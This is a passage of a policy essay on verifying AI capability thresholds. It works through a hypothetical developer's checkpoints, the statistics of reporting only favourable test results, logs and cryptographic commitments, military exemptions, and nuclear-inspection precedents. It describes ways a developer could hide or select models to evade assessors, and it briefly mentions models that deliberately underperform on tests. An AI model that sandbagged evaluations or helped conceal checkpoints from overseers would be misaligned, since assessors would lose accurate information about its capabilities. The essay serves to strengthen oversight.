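where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given point. Larkfield would therefore pass about 23 per cent of the time by luck. Now suppose that Larkfield makes ten equally capable variants, tests each one once and reports only the lowest result. The chance that at least one falls below 60 is

1 − (1 − 0.227)¹⁰ ≈ 0.92

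| Tests taken | Chance that the lowest is below 60 | Average lowest score | Average highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| 2 | 40% | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| 5 | 72% | 58.3 | 67.7 |
| 10 | 92% | 56.8 | 69.2 |
| 27 | 99.9% | 55.0 | 71.0 |

If Larkfield tested as many variants as Meta did before Llama 4, it could on average report a score of 71 to a leaderboard and 55 to an assessor for equally capable models.

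This calculation assumes that the ten errors are independent. Real errors would be partly correlated, because variants of one model face the same questions, the same time limits and often the same faulty test software. If these shared causes produced half of the variance in the errors, the chance would fall from 92 to about 66 per cent. If they produced all of it, the chance would be 23 per cent, the same as from testing one variant.

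The calculation also assumes that the assessor accepts a result from Larkfield's own ten tests. If the assessor retests the chosen variant, the chance goes back to 23 per cent, for the same reason that fresh votes remove luck on LMArena.

A fresh test is much less useful if the variants really differ. Suppose that measurement is perfect but the ten variants' true scores vary around 63 with the same standard deviation of 4. There is still a 92 per cent chance that at least one variant truly scores below 60, and Larkfield could probably identify it from routine internal tests. If Larkfield declared that variant, the assessor would measure it accurately but would be wrong to treat the result as true of the other nine.

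### What an assessor can learn from a selected score

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, showed that it can be a mistake to ignore a score because an interested party picked it. In their model, an evaluator judges something unknown, such as a candidate's ability. Another party privately sees several results and shows the evaluator only the most favourable. They compare this with the French competitive examination for teachers, in which candidates draw two subjects at random and choose the one they prefer.

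If the errors are normal and the evaluator knows about the selection, the best or worst of several results is more informative than one result chosen at random, because it varies less from one occasion to the next. In the Alder-3 example, a single test has a standard deviation of 4 points. The lowest of ten is on average 6.2 points too low, but its standard deviation is only 2.3 points.

An assessor who knew that Larkfield had run ten tests could correct for this by lowering the cut-off from 60 to 53.8. A model with a true score of 63 would then pass 11 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent after a single test. A model with a true score of 57 would be above the cut-off 9 per cent of the time, also down from 23 per cent. The assessor would make fewer mistakes in both directions, because knowing the lowest of ten results means knowing that the other nine were at least as high.

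Among other things, this requires the assessor to know how many tests Larkfield ran. If it believes there was one when there were ten, it will again pass Alder-3 92 per cent of the time. If it assumes ten tests and sets the cut-off at 53.8, an honest developer that ran one test on a model with a true score of 57 would have to stop about 78 per cent of the time, so developers would soon learn to run ten tests.

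The effect also depends on how the errors are distributed. Di Tillio and colleagues found that choosing the highest result makes it less informative when the errors are exponential, meaning that most are small but a few raise the score a lot. Choosing the lowest has the same effect when a few errors lower the score a lot. Tests of AI models may well have errors of this second kind, because a tester who gives a model too little time, or whose software crashes, can badly underestimate it, while a model rarely solves a hard problem by accident. With such errors and a standard deviation of 4, the lowest of ten results would have a standard deviation of about 5, so it would be less informative than a single random test.

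The theory also assumes that every result measures the same underlying ability, which is not true of checkpoints from different stages of training. Knowing exactly how Larkfield had chosen Birch-0 would not help the assessor work out what Birch-1 can do.

Di Tillio and colleagues also describe a situation in which selection stops being a problem. If a party can show as many results as it likes, one with favourable results has a reason to show them all, and the evaluator can treat anything missing as unfavourable, so eventually everyone discloses everything. This requires the evaluator to know what is missing, and an AI assessor would need a list of checkpoints to know that.

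### Logs, commitments, retests and margins

The simplest remedy is to let the assessor, rather than the developer, choose which checkpoints to test. Larkfield would keep a *checkpoint log* for each declared lineage, listing each checkpoint's parent, date, total FLOP and main uses, and the assessor would choose from it.

Choosing checkpoints at random would be a good way to check the log's accuracy, but it would often miss the strongest model. If one of 20 checkpoints is above the trigger, five random picks will include it only 25 per cent of the time. An assessor would do better to give all 20 a short test and then examine the highest scorers fully, along with whichever checkpoint Larkfield's engineers use most. The full examination should use new questions, since some of the top scorers in the short test will have done well by luck.

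A 60-day run that saves its weights every hour produces 1,440 checkpoints, and most are nearly identical to the ones before and after. The rules could require developers to keep one checkpoint from each stage of training and every checkpoint that people used. Storage would not be a serious obstacle, because a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and 20 checkpoints would need about 40 terabytes.

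Larkfield could still remove an inconvenient entry from its log or add a weak checkpoint made for the assessment. A *cryptographic commitment* makes this harder. When Larkfield saves a checkpoint, it uses a hash function to compute a short fingerprint of the file and sends that to the assessor. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the weights, but nobody can feasibly make a different file that matches it. If the assessor later asks for the checkpoint, it can compute the fingerprint of the file it receives and check that it matches the one Larkfield sent earlier. Larkfield would have to send its fingerprints before it knew which checkpoints the assessor would choose.

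A commitment proves that a file existed by a certain date and has not changed since, but it does not prove that Larkfield committed every file or reveal unlisted lineages. If Larkfield deletes a checkpoint, the assessor has its fingerprint but no model to test, so the rules would have to set how long developers must keep the weights. Converting a model to a more compact number format also changes its fingerprint, even though the model behaves almost the same, so the log would have to include conversions.

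Singh and colleagues proposed two similar rules for LMArena, which would permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. In the Alder-3 example, a limit of three tests would reduce Larkfield's chance of a passing result from 92 to 54 per cent. Publishing all the scores would help more, because the average of ten results has a standard deviation of about 1.3 and only about a 1 per cent chance of falling below 60.

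LMArena retests models after their release. Under its policy, updated in April 2026, developers may still test several variants privately, but a released model's score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If a model is listed before general release, its developer must publicly promise to release it within two weeks of the score, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

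Retesting would have caught the Maverick substitution, and it is probably the easiest of these remedies to adopt. But retesting only after public release would miss unreleased models such as Birch-1. Assessors would have to retest models wherever people use them, and again after significant further training, as the two Mythos results show. Evaluators placed inside laboratories could do this more easily than visitors. None of these remedies would solve the separate problem of models that deliberately underperform on tests.

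The last option is a safety margin, which requires a halt at a measured score somewhat below the trigger. To catch a model with a true score of 63 in 95 per cent of single tests, the assessor would need a cut-off of 56.4. To catch it as often when the developer reports the lowest of ten results, the assessor would need a cut-off of 52.7. An honest developer that tested a model with a true score of 55 once would have to stop 36 per cent of the time with the higher cut-off and 72 per cent of the time with the lower one.

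It makes sense to leave a small margin for measurement error, but a margin cannot make up for testing the wrong checkpoint. Birch-0 and Birch-1 are 35 points apart. If the assessor lowered the cut-off from 60 to 25 to allow for that gap, Larkfield would have to stop all its models except Alder-0.

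## Can military and classified programmes be kept outside?

A checkpoint log doesn't help an assessor with a lineage that the government never has to list. Birch-2, Larkfield's model for its country's defence ministry, has the highest score of the company's six checkpoints and is also the easiest to keep from an assessor. If an agreement covers military models and the government leaves Birch-2 out, it is hiding a programme, and evidence that the model exists would prove a breach. That evidence would not prove a breach if the agreement exempted military models, and the assessor would have no right to ask for the weights.

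A government can also stretch an exemption by claiming it for Birch-1 as well as Birch-2, or by calling a whole building military because one team there does secret work. Arms control negotiators have dealt with similar arguments.

### Nuclear fuel for submarines

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, but they may use nuclear material for other military purposes, such as powering a submarine. INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement for these countries, covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities. Paragraph 14 sets out how a country can take material out of inspection for a permitted military use.

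The state tells the IAEA what the military activity is. It confirms that it has not promised to use the nuclear material only peacefully, and that it will not make weapons from it while inspections are stopped. The two sides then agree, as far as possible, on how long or in what circumstances inspections will stop. The state has to keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material, and inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA's consent covers only timing, procedure and reporting, and does not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

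Inspectors would therefore know how much material had left their view, but not what the navy was doing with it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report by a former research arm of the US Congress, a state also may not build a separate fuel cycle outside inspection to supply its submarines, so the fuel has to come from the declared stock.

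No state had used paragraph 14 by May 2025, when China sent the IAEA a summary of a workshop it had held in Vienna on AUKUS, the plan for the United States and Britain to supply Australia with submarines that run on weapons-grade uranium. The summary, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2025), reports that participants disagreed about what counts as a permitted military activity, who decides what is classified, and how anyone could verify fuel in a submarine at sea. Some objected to a 2022 change in the IAEA's glossary, which used to require the Board of Governors to approve such arrangements in advance and now requires only a report to the Board.

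China opposes the submarine plan and chose the topic, so its summary is not neutral. But paragraph 14 does leave those points open, more than fifty years after negotiators wrote it. An AI agreement with an equally brief defence clause could leave its meaning unsettled for just as long.

### Sites that governments choose to open

The treaty does not oblige its five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) to accept inspections, but each has volunteered some of its civil sites for them. The United States made its offer in 1967 because other countries feared that inspections would disrupt their nuclear industries and expose trade secrets, while American firms would not be inspected. According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008), the US government decides which facilities are eligible, excluding those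 with "direct national security significance", and the IAEA picks from that list. The list had more than 200 entries in 1980, and by 2008 the IAEA had selected about eighteen of them.

The IAEA had little reason to select more, since a state that already has thousands of warheads gains nothing by diverting power-plant fuel. The offers mattered because they showed that inspection was bearable, but nobody can learn from them what a weapon state has. The US government itself determines what has national security significance (Federal Register, 2008). Before the United States sent the IAEA a longer list under a later agreement, the president certified that every department with a security interest in a site had examined it, according to a White House notice. The United States then published the list in 2009, while other weapon states had shared theirs only with the IAEA (International Panel on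 Fissile Materials, *List of U.S. nuclear facilities declared to the IAEA under Additional Protocol*, 2017).

Britain can also take material back out of safeguards. Its agreement, as published by the UK government (2024), allows exclusions "for national security reasons only". A minister told Parliament in the 1990s that Britain had sent 571 advance notices of withdrawal since May 1979, mostly for transfers to Ministry of Defence sites (Hansard, *Safeguards Agreement*). Some of that material was sent only for processing and then returned. Withdrawals are now minor. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Withdrawals for 2025* lists shielding material and small laboratory quantities, including one notice for five grams of uranium.

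The IAEA limits its findings on the five nuclear-weapon states to the facilities selected for safeguards. For 2024 it concluded that nuclear material in "selected facilities" in those states had stayed in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements", as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An AI assessor that had seen only Alder could limit its findings in the same way, but a headline about Larkfield's score of 40 would probably leave out that limit.

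India, which has nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty, negotiated its own separation of civilian and military programmes. It offered to open the civilian part to inspectors in return for being able to buy foreign reactors and fuel. *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (Ministry of External Affairs, 2006) put 14 of India's 22 thermal power reactors, operating or under construction, on the civilian list. The share of thermal capacity under inspection would rise from 19 to 65 per cent by 2014.

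Those figures are accurate but make India's offer look larger than it was. Four of the 14 reactors were already under inspection and two more were large Russian units still under construction, so India was newly offering eight reactors of its own design. It left out another eight, which Varadarajan (2006), in *Nuclear separation plan*, listed as two at Kalpakkam, two at Tarapur and four at Kaiga. Their capacities add up to 2,400 megawatts. India also excluded both of its fast breeder reactors. Breeders can produce more plutonium than they consume, and plutonium can be used in bombs. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that US experts thought the types of facility mattered as well as the number.

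India's reasons would be familiar to an AI company. Its weapons work had grown out of its power programme, and the government described the two as part of one "undifferentiated" whole. The choice of which facilities to classify as civilian was "solely an Indian determination". A facility with no military role could be left off the civilian list if it was inside a larger strategic site. Under that rule, Larkfield could exempt all of Birch because Birch-2 shares a building with it.

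### Soviet tanks under naval command

Twenty-two NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) on 19 November 1990. It limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The states exchanged lists of their forces the day before signing. US officials thought the Soviet list was short by 20,000 to 40,000 items, according to a history of the treaty on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group.

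Most of the missing equipment had left the treaty's area. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* explains that the Soviet Union had moved more than 50,000 items east of the Urals in 1990, which was legal because the treaty had not yet been signed. The Soviet foreign minister had also sent Washington the figures in October. The Americans had mistaken much of this lawful movement for concealment, and by January US intelligence had cut its estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000 or 3,000 items.

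The other dispute was about labels. The Soviet high command had transferred three army divisions to naval infantry and coastal defence, and argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. It made the same claim for personnel carriers that guarded its strategic missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, a US legal commentary, has the numbers:

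| Force | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | – | 1,701 | – |

The transfer also affected inspections. The treaty based each state's quota on its number of inspectable units, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification* puts the quota for the first 120 days at 20 per cent. Land-based naval units did not count towards it and could refuse a visit. The number of inspectable Soviet units had fallen from about 1,500 to under 1,000, mainly because many units had given up their equipment. At 20 per cent, that would cut the first round from about 300 inspections to fewer than 200.

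The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet reading, and President Bush held the treaty back from the Senate. But the United States was partly responsible for the naval exemption. One explanation US officials gave the Los Angeles Times (1991) for the Soviet position was that the Soviet general staff wanted to remind Washington that it had insisted on leaving naval forces out of the treaty. In March Moscow offered to count half of the disputed weapons (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Offer U.S. ‘Half a Loaf’ on European Arms Treaty*).

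The governments settled in Vienna on 14 June 1991, and neither side had to give up its interpretation. The Soviet Union promised, in a legally binding statement outside the treaty, to cap its naval and coastal forces at their existing size and to cut the equipment of its other forces by the amount those units held: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. The naval units became open to challenge inspections. The missile guards kept up to 1,701 personnel carriers, which did not count against the Soviet ceiling. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, American negotiators accepted this partly because they worried about the security of Soviet nuclear weapons if the country became unstable. All other equipment of the types the treaty limited would count regardless of which service commanded it.

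Moscow also pledged to destroy or convert 14,500 items east of the Urals by the end of 1995, without inspections. This uninspected work was the part of the bargain that fell behind schedule. Russia missed the deadline, citing the cost, and in 1996 the signatories accepted a new deadline of 2000.

An AI agreement could borrow the idea of compensation. A government that insisted Birch-1 was military could keep the label if it gave up an equal amount of permitted computing elsewhere. This would work for computing power, which is as interchangeable as tanks, but not for abilities, since deleting ten weak models does not make up for one that scores 70. As with the move east, an agreement that counted only models trained after it took effect, or only those trained in certain countries, would give developers a reason to finish their largest runs early or elsewhere. An opening declaration would therefore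 have to include existing models.

### Defence clauses in AI law

The AI texts that governments have adopted so far mostly exclude defence and require little in return. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. According to its preamble, the Act does cover systems with both military and civilian purposes, and military systems later put to civilian use. It would therefore exclude Birch-2 but cover a chatbot that Larkfield sold to both the army and the public.

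The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes matters of national defence under Article 3. Parties also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still comply with international law. California's SB 53 excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The UN General Assembly's August 2025 resolution, which created the scientific panel on AI, limited the panel to the non-military domain.

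Recent proposals on military AI are mostly about how armed forces use it. Shortly before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, experts from a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University proposed a hotline, human control of serious cyberattacks, and red lines around nuclear command systems. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported that neither government had endorsed the ideas. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that both countries would mean the same thing by it. The term "military model" would also need a shared definition. The proposals, as reported, do not include declaration or inspection of either country's military models.

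| Arrangement | What stays outside | Who draws the line | What outsiders still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 14 | Material in permitted military use | The state, under an arrangement with the IAEA | Total quantity and composition |
| US voluntary offer | Sites with direct national security significance | The US government | A list of the other sites |
| India's 2006 plan | Eight power reactors, both breeders and other strategic sites | India | Inspection results for the civilian list |
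| CFE settlement, 1991 | Up to 1,701 personnel carriers | All 22 states, by negotiation | The ceiling |
| EU AI Act | Systems solely for defence or national security | The developer or government at first, then the courts | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention | Defence, and national security if a party so chooses | Each party | Nothing specific |

Under the nuclear and CFE arrangements, outsiders at least learn something about the size of what is exempt, or about what lies next to it. The two AI texts provide no such information because they were written to regulate products and protect rights, which did not require an inventory.

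### One base model for civilian and classified users

Unlike a kilogram of uranium, a model can be in civilian and military use at the same time. When Larkfield gives the defence ministry a copy of Birch-1, it keeps the original. The ministry's version differs from Larkfield's only by further training on classified material, which used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4 per cent of the lineage's total of 1.25 × 10²⁶. Larkfield did the other 96 per cent for its own purposes.

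If the exemption applies to a model's use, only Birch-2 is exempt, and the assessor can still test Birch-1 and find a score of 70. If it applies to a lineage or a site, as India's did, all of Birch is exempt, along with 78 per cent of Larkfield's computing. Birch-1 would not qualify as military under the EU's "exclusively" test, because Larkfield's own engineers use it. Larkfield could get around that by having the ministry pay for the base run and letting its own engineers use the model only later. Distillation could also carry knowledge back to the public side. If Larkfield trained an Alder assistant on Birch-2's answers, only people with clearance would know where some of the assistant's abilities came from.

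Companies already make versions of their models for government use. Microsoft disclosed in May 2024 that it had put GPT-4 on a cloud network cut off from the internet for US intelligence agencies. That copy could read secret files but did not learn from them, so it was a classified use of an ordinary model. Anthropic went further in June 2025 with Claude Gov, a set of models built for US national security customers. It said these models refuse less often when handling classified material and better understand intelligence documents and cybersecurity data. It also said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models, but its announcement included no test scores or computing totals and did not name the parent models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

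These announcements show that government versions exist and that at least some involve further training, but not how far any of them is ahead of or behind the public version. A version that refuses less could score higher on a test of dangerous ability even if it had no new abilities, because a refusal usually counts as a failure.

### Why governments want an exemption, and what it would cost

No major power has accepted an inspection agreement that reached its most sensitive work without some protection for that work. Even with a national security exclusion, the United States took more than ten years to adopt the Additional Protocol, which strengthened earlier nuclear inspection agreements. It signed in 1998, the Senate consented in 2004, Congress passed the necessary law in 2006, and the agreement took effect in January 2009. An AI treaty that opened defence ministries to foreign testers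 would probably never take effect.

Governments also reasonably fear leaks. A tester who checks whether Birch-2 can break into a certain kind of network learns which networks the ministry cares about. The tester's questions are sensitive too, since a ministry that has seen them could train its model on them. Foreign staff might also be working for an intelligence service.

One argument against an exemption is that capability triggers are meant to catch dangerous abilities, and armed forces want some of those abilities, particularly in cyber operations. A defence ministry may also remove refusals that a company would keep, and fewer outsiders examine the resulting model. A trigger that stopped only civilian development would also push chips and researchers towards exempt military programmes, much as the Soviet high command moved divisions into an exempt category.

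Public evidence suggests that governments mostly adapt commercial models. If so, an assessor who saw every commercial base model would currently miss fairly little. That could change quickly once an agreement made it an advantage to classify a model as military. I think a treaty should distinguish between exemptions for adapting commercial models and exemptions for building new ones.

### Managed access to classified models

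*Managed access* lets inspectors check one point without seeing unrelated secrets. The US Additional Protocol uses it for sites near sensitive work. Inspectors do not make routine visits, but they can ask for access if they doubt that the US declaration is complete, normally after consultations have failed to settle the matter. Some participants in the Vienna workshop suggested using information barriers for submarine fuel. These devices measure something secret and display only an agreed answer.

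For Birch-2, the agreed answer could be whether the model scores above 60. Larkfield would send the assessor a fingerprint of the weights when the ministry began using them. The assessor would bring its questions to the ministry's building on a sealed computer with no network connection. Ministry staff would load the weights, and the computer would check them against the fingerprint, run the test and show "above" or "below". Staff would then destroy the computer's storage, so neither the weights nor the questions left the room.

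No AI assessor is known to have tested a classified model on a computer that reports only whether the model's score passes a cut-off. Both sides would have to inspect the computer beforehand, the ministry in case it could be used to smuggle out data and the assessor in case the ministry had tampered with it. A matching fingerprint would show that the tested model was the one on record, but not that it was the one in daily use. Even yes-or-no answers could reveal the score. If the assessor could change the cut-off each time, seven answers would be enough to find a whole-number score on a 100-point scale, since they can distinguish 2⁷, or 128, possibilities. The rules would have to fix the cut-off and limit the number of tests.

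Testing the parent model would often be easier. An assessor could examine Birch-1 outside the ministry and give it further training on unclassified tasks to estimate what Birch-2 can do. This would work with Larkfield's figures, because Birch-1 is already ten points above the trigger. It would work less well if the classified data taught the model a narrow skill unlike the unclassified tasks.

### Counting computing power, with a capped exemption

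Another approach is to count every large training run, whoever ordered it, as the CFE settlement counted most tanks regardless of who commanded them. A military entry might give only the FLOP total, the dates and the parent model. Birch-0 would appear because of its size. Birch-2 would appear only if the rule also counted the compute used to train the models it was built from, since its own run used half the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Governments would object, correctly, that a FLOP total reveals the scale of their effort, but the IAEA would get comparable figures for submarine fuel under paragraph 14. Whether anyone could check the entries depends on the monitoring of computing sites.

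Negotiators could then allow each party an exemption of the same fixed size. INFCIRC/153 has a provision of this kind, apart from paragraph 14. A state can have up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium exempted from inspection, in total across the country, and the limit takes account of quality. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts at its weight times its enrichment, and anything lower at its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. Ten kilograms of 5 per cent uranium therefore counts as

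10 × 5 × 0.05² = 0.125 kg

while ten kilograms of 90 per cent uranium counts as 9 kg and is far over the limit. The IAEA regards 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a state could not get near one through this exemption alone.

An AI agreement could allow each party 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year for training that it did not have to explain. At Larkfield's rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, that is about 400 chips running all year. The ministry could make one Birch-2 a year, but would need 20 years' allowance to train Birch-0. A cap of this size would let governments adapt models but not build large ones in secret.

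The cap would be safe only if the ministry had to start from a declared base model, for the same reason that submarine fuel has to come from declared stock. Otherwise a small exempt run starting from an undeclared Birch-1 would still produce a model that scores 75. Even with that rule, the distilled student described earlier would fit within one year's allowance, since it takes 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the computing used to generate its teacher's outputs. Negotiators might want to weight computing by the strength of the model it starts from, as the IAEA weights uranium by enrichment, but there is no agreed formula.

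Equal caps would also affect countries differently. For a country with a few hundred advanced chips, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year might cover its whole national effort, leaving it nothing to declare. As developers learn to get more from each operation, the same cap would allow a stronger model every year, so the parties would have to keep lowering it, over the objections of defence ministries that had planned around the old number.

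## How were incomplete nuclear declarations found out?

An exemption for submarine fuel, or for a fixed amount of computing, is safe only if the declaration it applies to is complete. For about twenty years, IAEA inspectors had no routine way to check whether countries' declarations were complete. They learned how mostly from cases where a country had left something out.

### Accounts that balance

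A country that signs the IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, sends in an *initial report* on all the nuclear material it must place under inspection. After that, inspectors work much like auditors. Each facility records what comes in and goes out, and about once a year its staff measure everything on the premises. They then calculate the *material unaccounted for*:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

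A fuel plant that starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg should finish with 520 kg. If its staff measure 519.6 kg, then 0.4 kg is unaccounted for, and inspectors have to decide whether measurement error could explain it. They also take their own measurements and put seals and cameras on stores so that nobody can move material unseen between visits.

Suppose the country keeps another 50 kg in a building it never reported. None of the four terms includes it, so the MUF is still 0.4 kg. The method can detect only material that goes missing after it has entered the accounts. Inspectors therefore tacitly assumed that the initial report was complete. The model agreement let the IAEA ask for a *special inspection* if it found a country's information inadequate, but the IAEA first demanded one at an undeclared site in 1993.

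Compute accounting has the same limit, since it covers only the buildings that an assessor knows about.

### Iraq's work beside the inspected reactors

By 1990 IAEA inspectors were visiting Iraq's declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year, and found all of it accounted for. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to list everything related to nuclear weapons and let inspectors go wherever they chose. Iraq denied that it had been enriching uranium. In June inspectors acting on American intelligence photographed a convoy of trucks carrying calutrons, machines that use huge magnets to separate uranium isotopes, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in early July. In September inspectors found papers on bomb design in a Baghdad office building, and Iraqi officials held them in the car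 park for four days when they refused to give the papers back.

Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no reason to enter because Iraq had reported no nuclear material there. The inspectors correctly found that Iraq's report was accurate about the declared fuel, but the report left out most of what mattered.

Intelligence, including information from an Iraqi defector, helped expose the gap in Iraq's declaration, as did inspection rights that no country would have granted voluntarily. An AI agreement might also benefit from defectors and whistleblowers, since a large secret training project needs many engineers, but it could not count on inspection rights imposed on a defeated country. Data centres are hard to hide, but unlike with calutrons, aerial images cannot show what they are being used for, whether answering customers' questions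 or training a model like Birch.

### North Korea's first report

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and should have brought a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months. It did so on 10 April 1992 and sent its initial report on 4 May.

Before North Korea submitted its report, the IAEA had officially known only about a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a test assembly, according to Fischer (1997) in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an excerpt from his history of the organisation. The report added a 5-megawatt reactor that North Korea had built itself at Nyongbyon, a fuel plant, two much larger reactors under construction and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was really a reprocessing plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. So many disclosures could easily have suggested that nothing else was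 missing.

North Korean officials also showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. They said that it came from damaged fuel rods, that they had extracted it in a single operation, or "campaign", in 1990, and that it was all they had, apart from a few grams from an experiment in the 1970s. Inspectors began work within weeks and took samples of the plutonium and of the plant's liquid waste. By July the sample results did not match the officials' account.

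### How waste can contradict plutonium

Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons. Most of it is plutonium-239 at first, but the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of it turns into plutonium-240. The ratio of the two can therefore be used to work out how long the fuel was in the reactor.

A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium, but a little always stays in the waste. Because all plutonium isotopes behave almost identically in this process, the trace left behind has the same isotopic mixture as the extracted plutonium. If the extracted plutonium is, say, 2.5 per cent plutonium-240 and the trace is 3.5 per cent, they cannot both come from the same batch of fuel. There must then be other waste that matches the extracted plutonium, and other plutonium that matches the waste.

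In a statement to the Security Council, IAEA director general Hans Blix compared North Korea's nuclear waste and its declared plutonium to two gloves "which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). He said there should be two more gloves to complete the pairs, because the waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the declared plutonium to waste that inspectors had not seen.

Plutonium can also be dated. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years, and reprocessing removes the americium that has built up so far. The ratio of americium to plutonium-241 therefore works like a stopwatch that starts at extraction:

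americium-241 / plutonium-241 ≈ e^(0.0485 × *t*) − 1

where *t* is the number of years since then. For samples taken in the middle of 1992, plutonium extracted one year earlier would have a ratio of about 5 per cent. After two years the ratio would be about 10 per cent, and after three years about 16 per cent. Samples with clearly different ages cannot all come from a single campaign in 1990, unless someone mixed old and new material. Blix told the Council that the IAEA's analyses suggested several campaigns.

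None of this could show how much plutonium was missing, because a ratio is the same in ten grams as in ten kilograms. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) says the agency could only tell North Korea that it might have "grams or kilograms" of additional plutonium. To estimate the amount, inspectors needed to find the missing waste and measure its volume and concentration. Blix said that each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The declared plutonium would therefore have left less than 20 cubic metres, and the 8 kg needed for a bomb would have left about 1,600. That much radioactive liquid is far harder to hide than the plutonium itself, since a few kilograms of plutonium is no bigger than a fist.

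### The building and the buried store

The search for waste led to two places at Nyongbyon. One was a building near the reprocessing plant, which North Korea let two IAEA officials enter briefly in September 1992. They saw one storey with some military equipment in it. The IAEA later studied satellite pictures taken during construction, which showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. Its layout strongly suggested a waste store.

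Satellite pictures from the autumn showed workers covering another location with earth, across the road from a waste site that North Korea had shown to inspectors. The workers removed the road leading to the covered location and planted trees and shrubs. The location's layout resembled that of the waste site at Tuwaitha, which the IAEA knew from its work in Iraq. Fischer says the pictures came from the United States.

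North Korea objected that both sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on information from a third party. The IAEA replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the initial report, so it could not ignore what it had learned about the sites. Having the samples first made its position much stronger, because North Korea could have presented the whole dispute as an American accusation if the satellite pictures had come first. Blix wrote that North Korea's military label for the sites "in no way immunizes them from inspection", and he offered arrangements to protect secrets unrelated to the plutonium.

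The dispute then moved quickly:

- On 9 February 1993, after talks in Vienna and Pyongyang had failed, Blix formally requested a special inspection of both places.
- On 25 February the IAEA's Board of Governors, its 35-nation governing body, saw the satellite pictures in a closed session, called access "essential and urgent", and told Blix to report back within a month.
- On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
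- On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

The IAEA's Board said that the agency was "not able to verify" that North Korea had diverted no material to weapons. It did not say that North Korea had a bomb, because the samples could not show that. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but still refused the special inspection, and in August it let inspectors carry out only part of their routine work, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993).

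Inspectors could also have used the fuel in North Korea's 5-megawatt reactor to judge whether the country had separated grams or kilograms of plutonium. North Korea said the reactor still contained its first load of fuel. The rods would show less exposure than expected for the reactor's whole working life if North Korea had secretly replaced them. Inspectors needed to know each rod's original position, since exposure varies across a reactor. In May 1994 North Korea rejected the IAEA's plan for sampling the rods and hurriedly unloaded them in a way that made the fuel's history almost impossible to reconstruct.

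That October the United States and North Korea agreed on a freeze. North Korea did not have to open the two suspected waste stores until a consortium had built a significant part of two new power reactors, which Fischer says meant a wait of at least five to seven years. The wait was longer than that. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) counts 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the key issues. At the end of 2002 North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors. The IAEA never verified the initial report. Its chemists had found a discrepancy in about two months, but the size of the discrepancy was still unknown after ten years of diplomacy.

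### A training run has no isotopes

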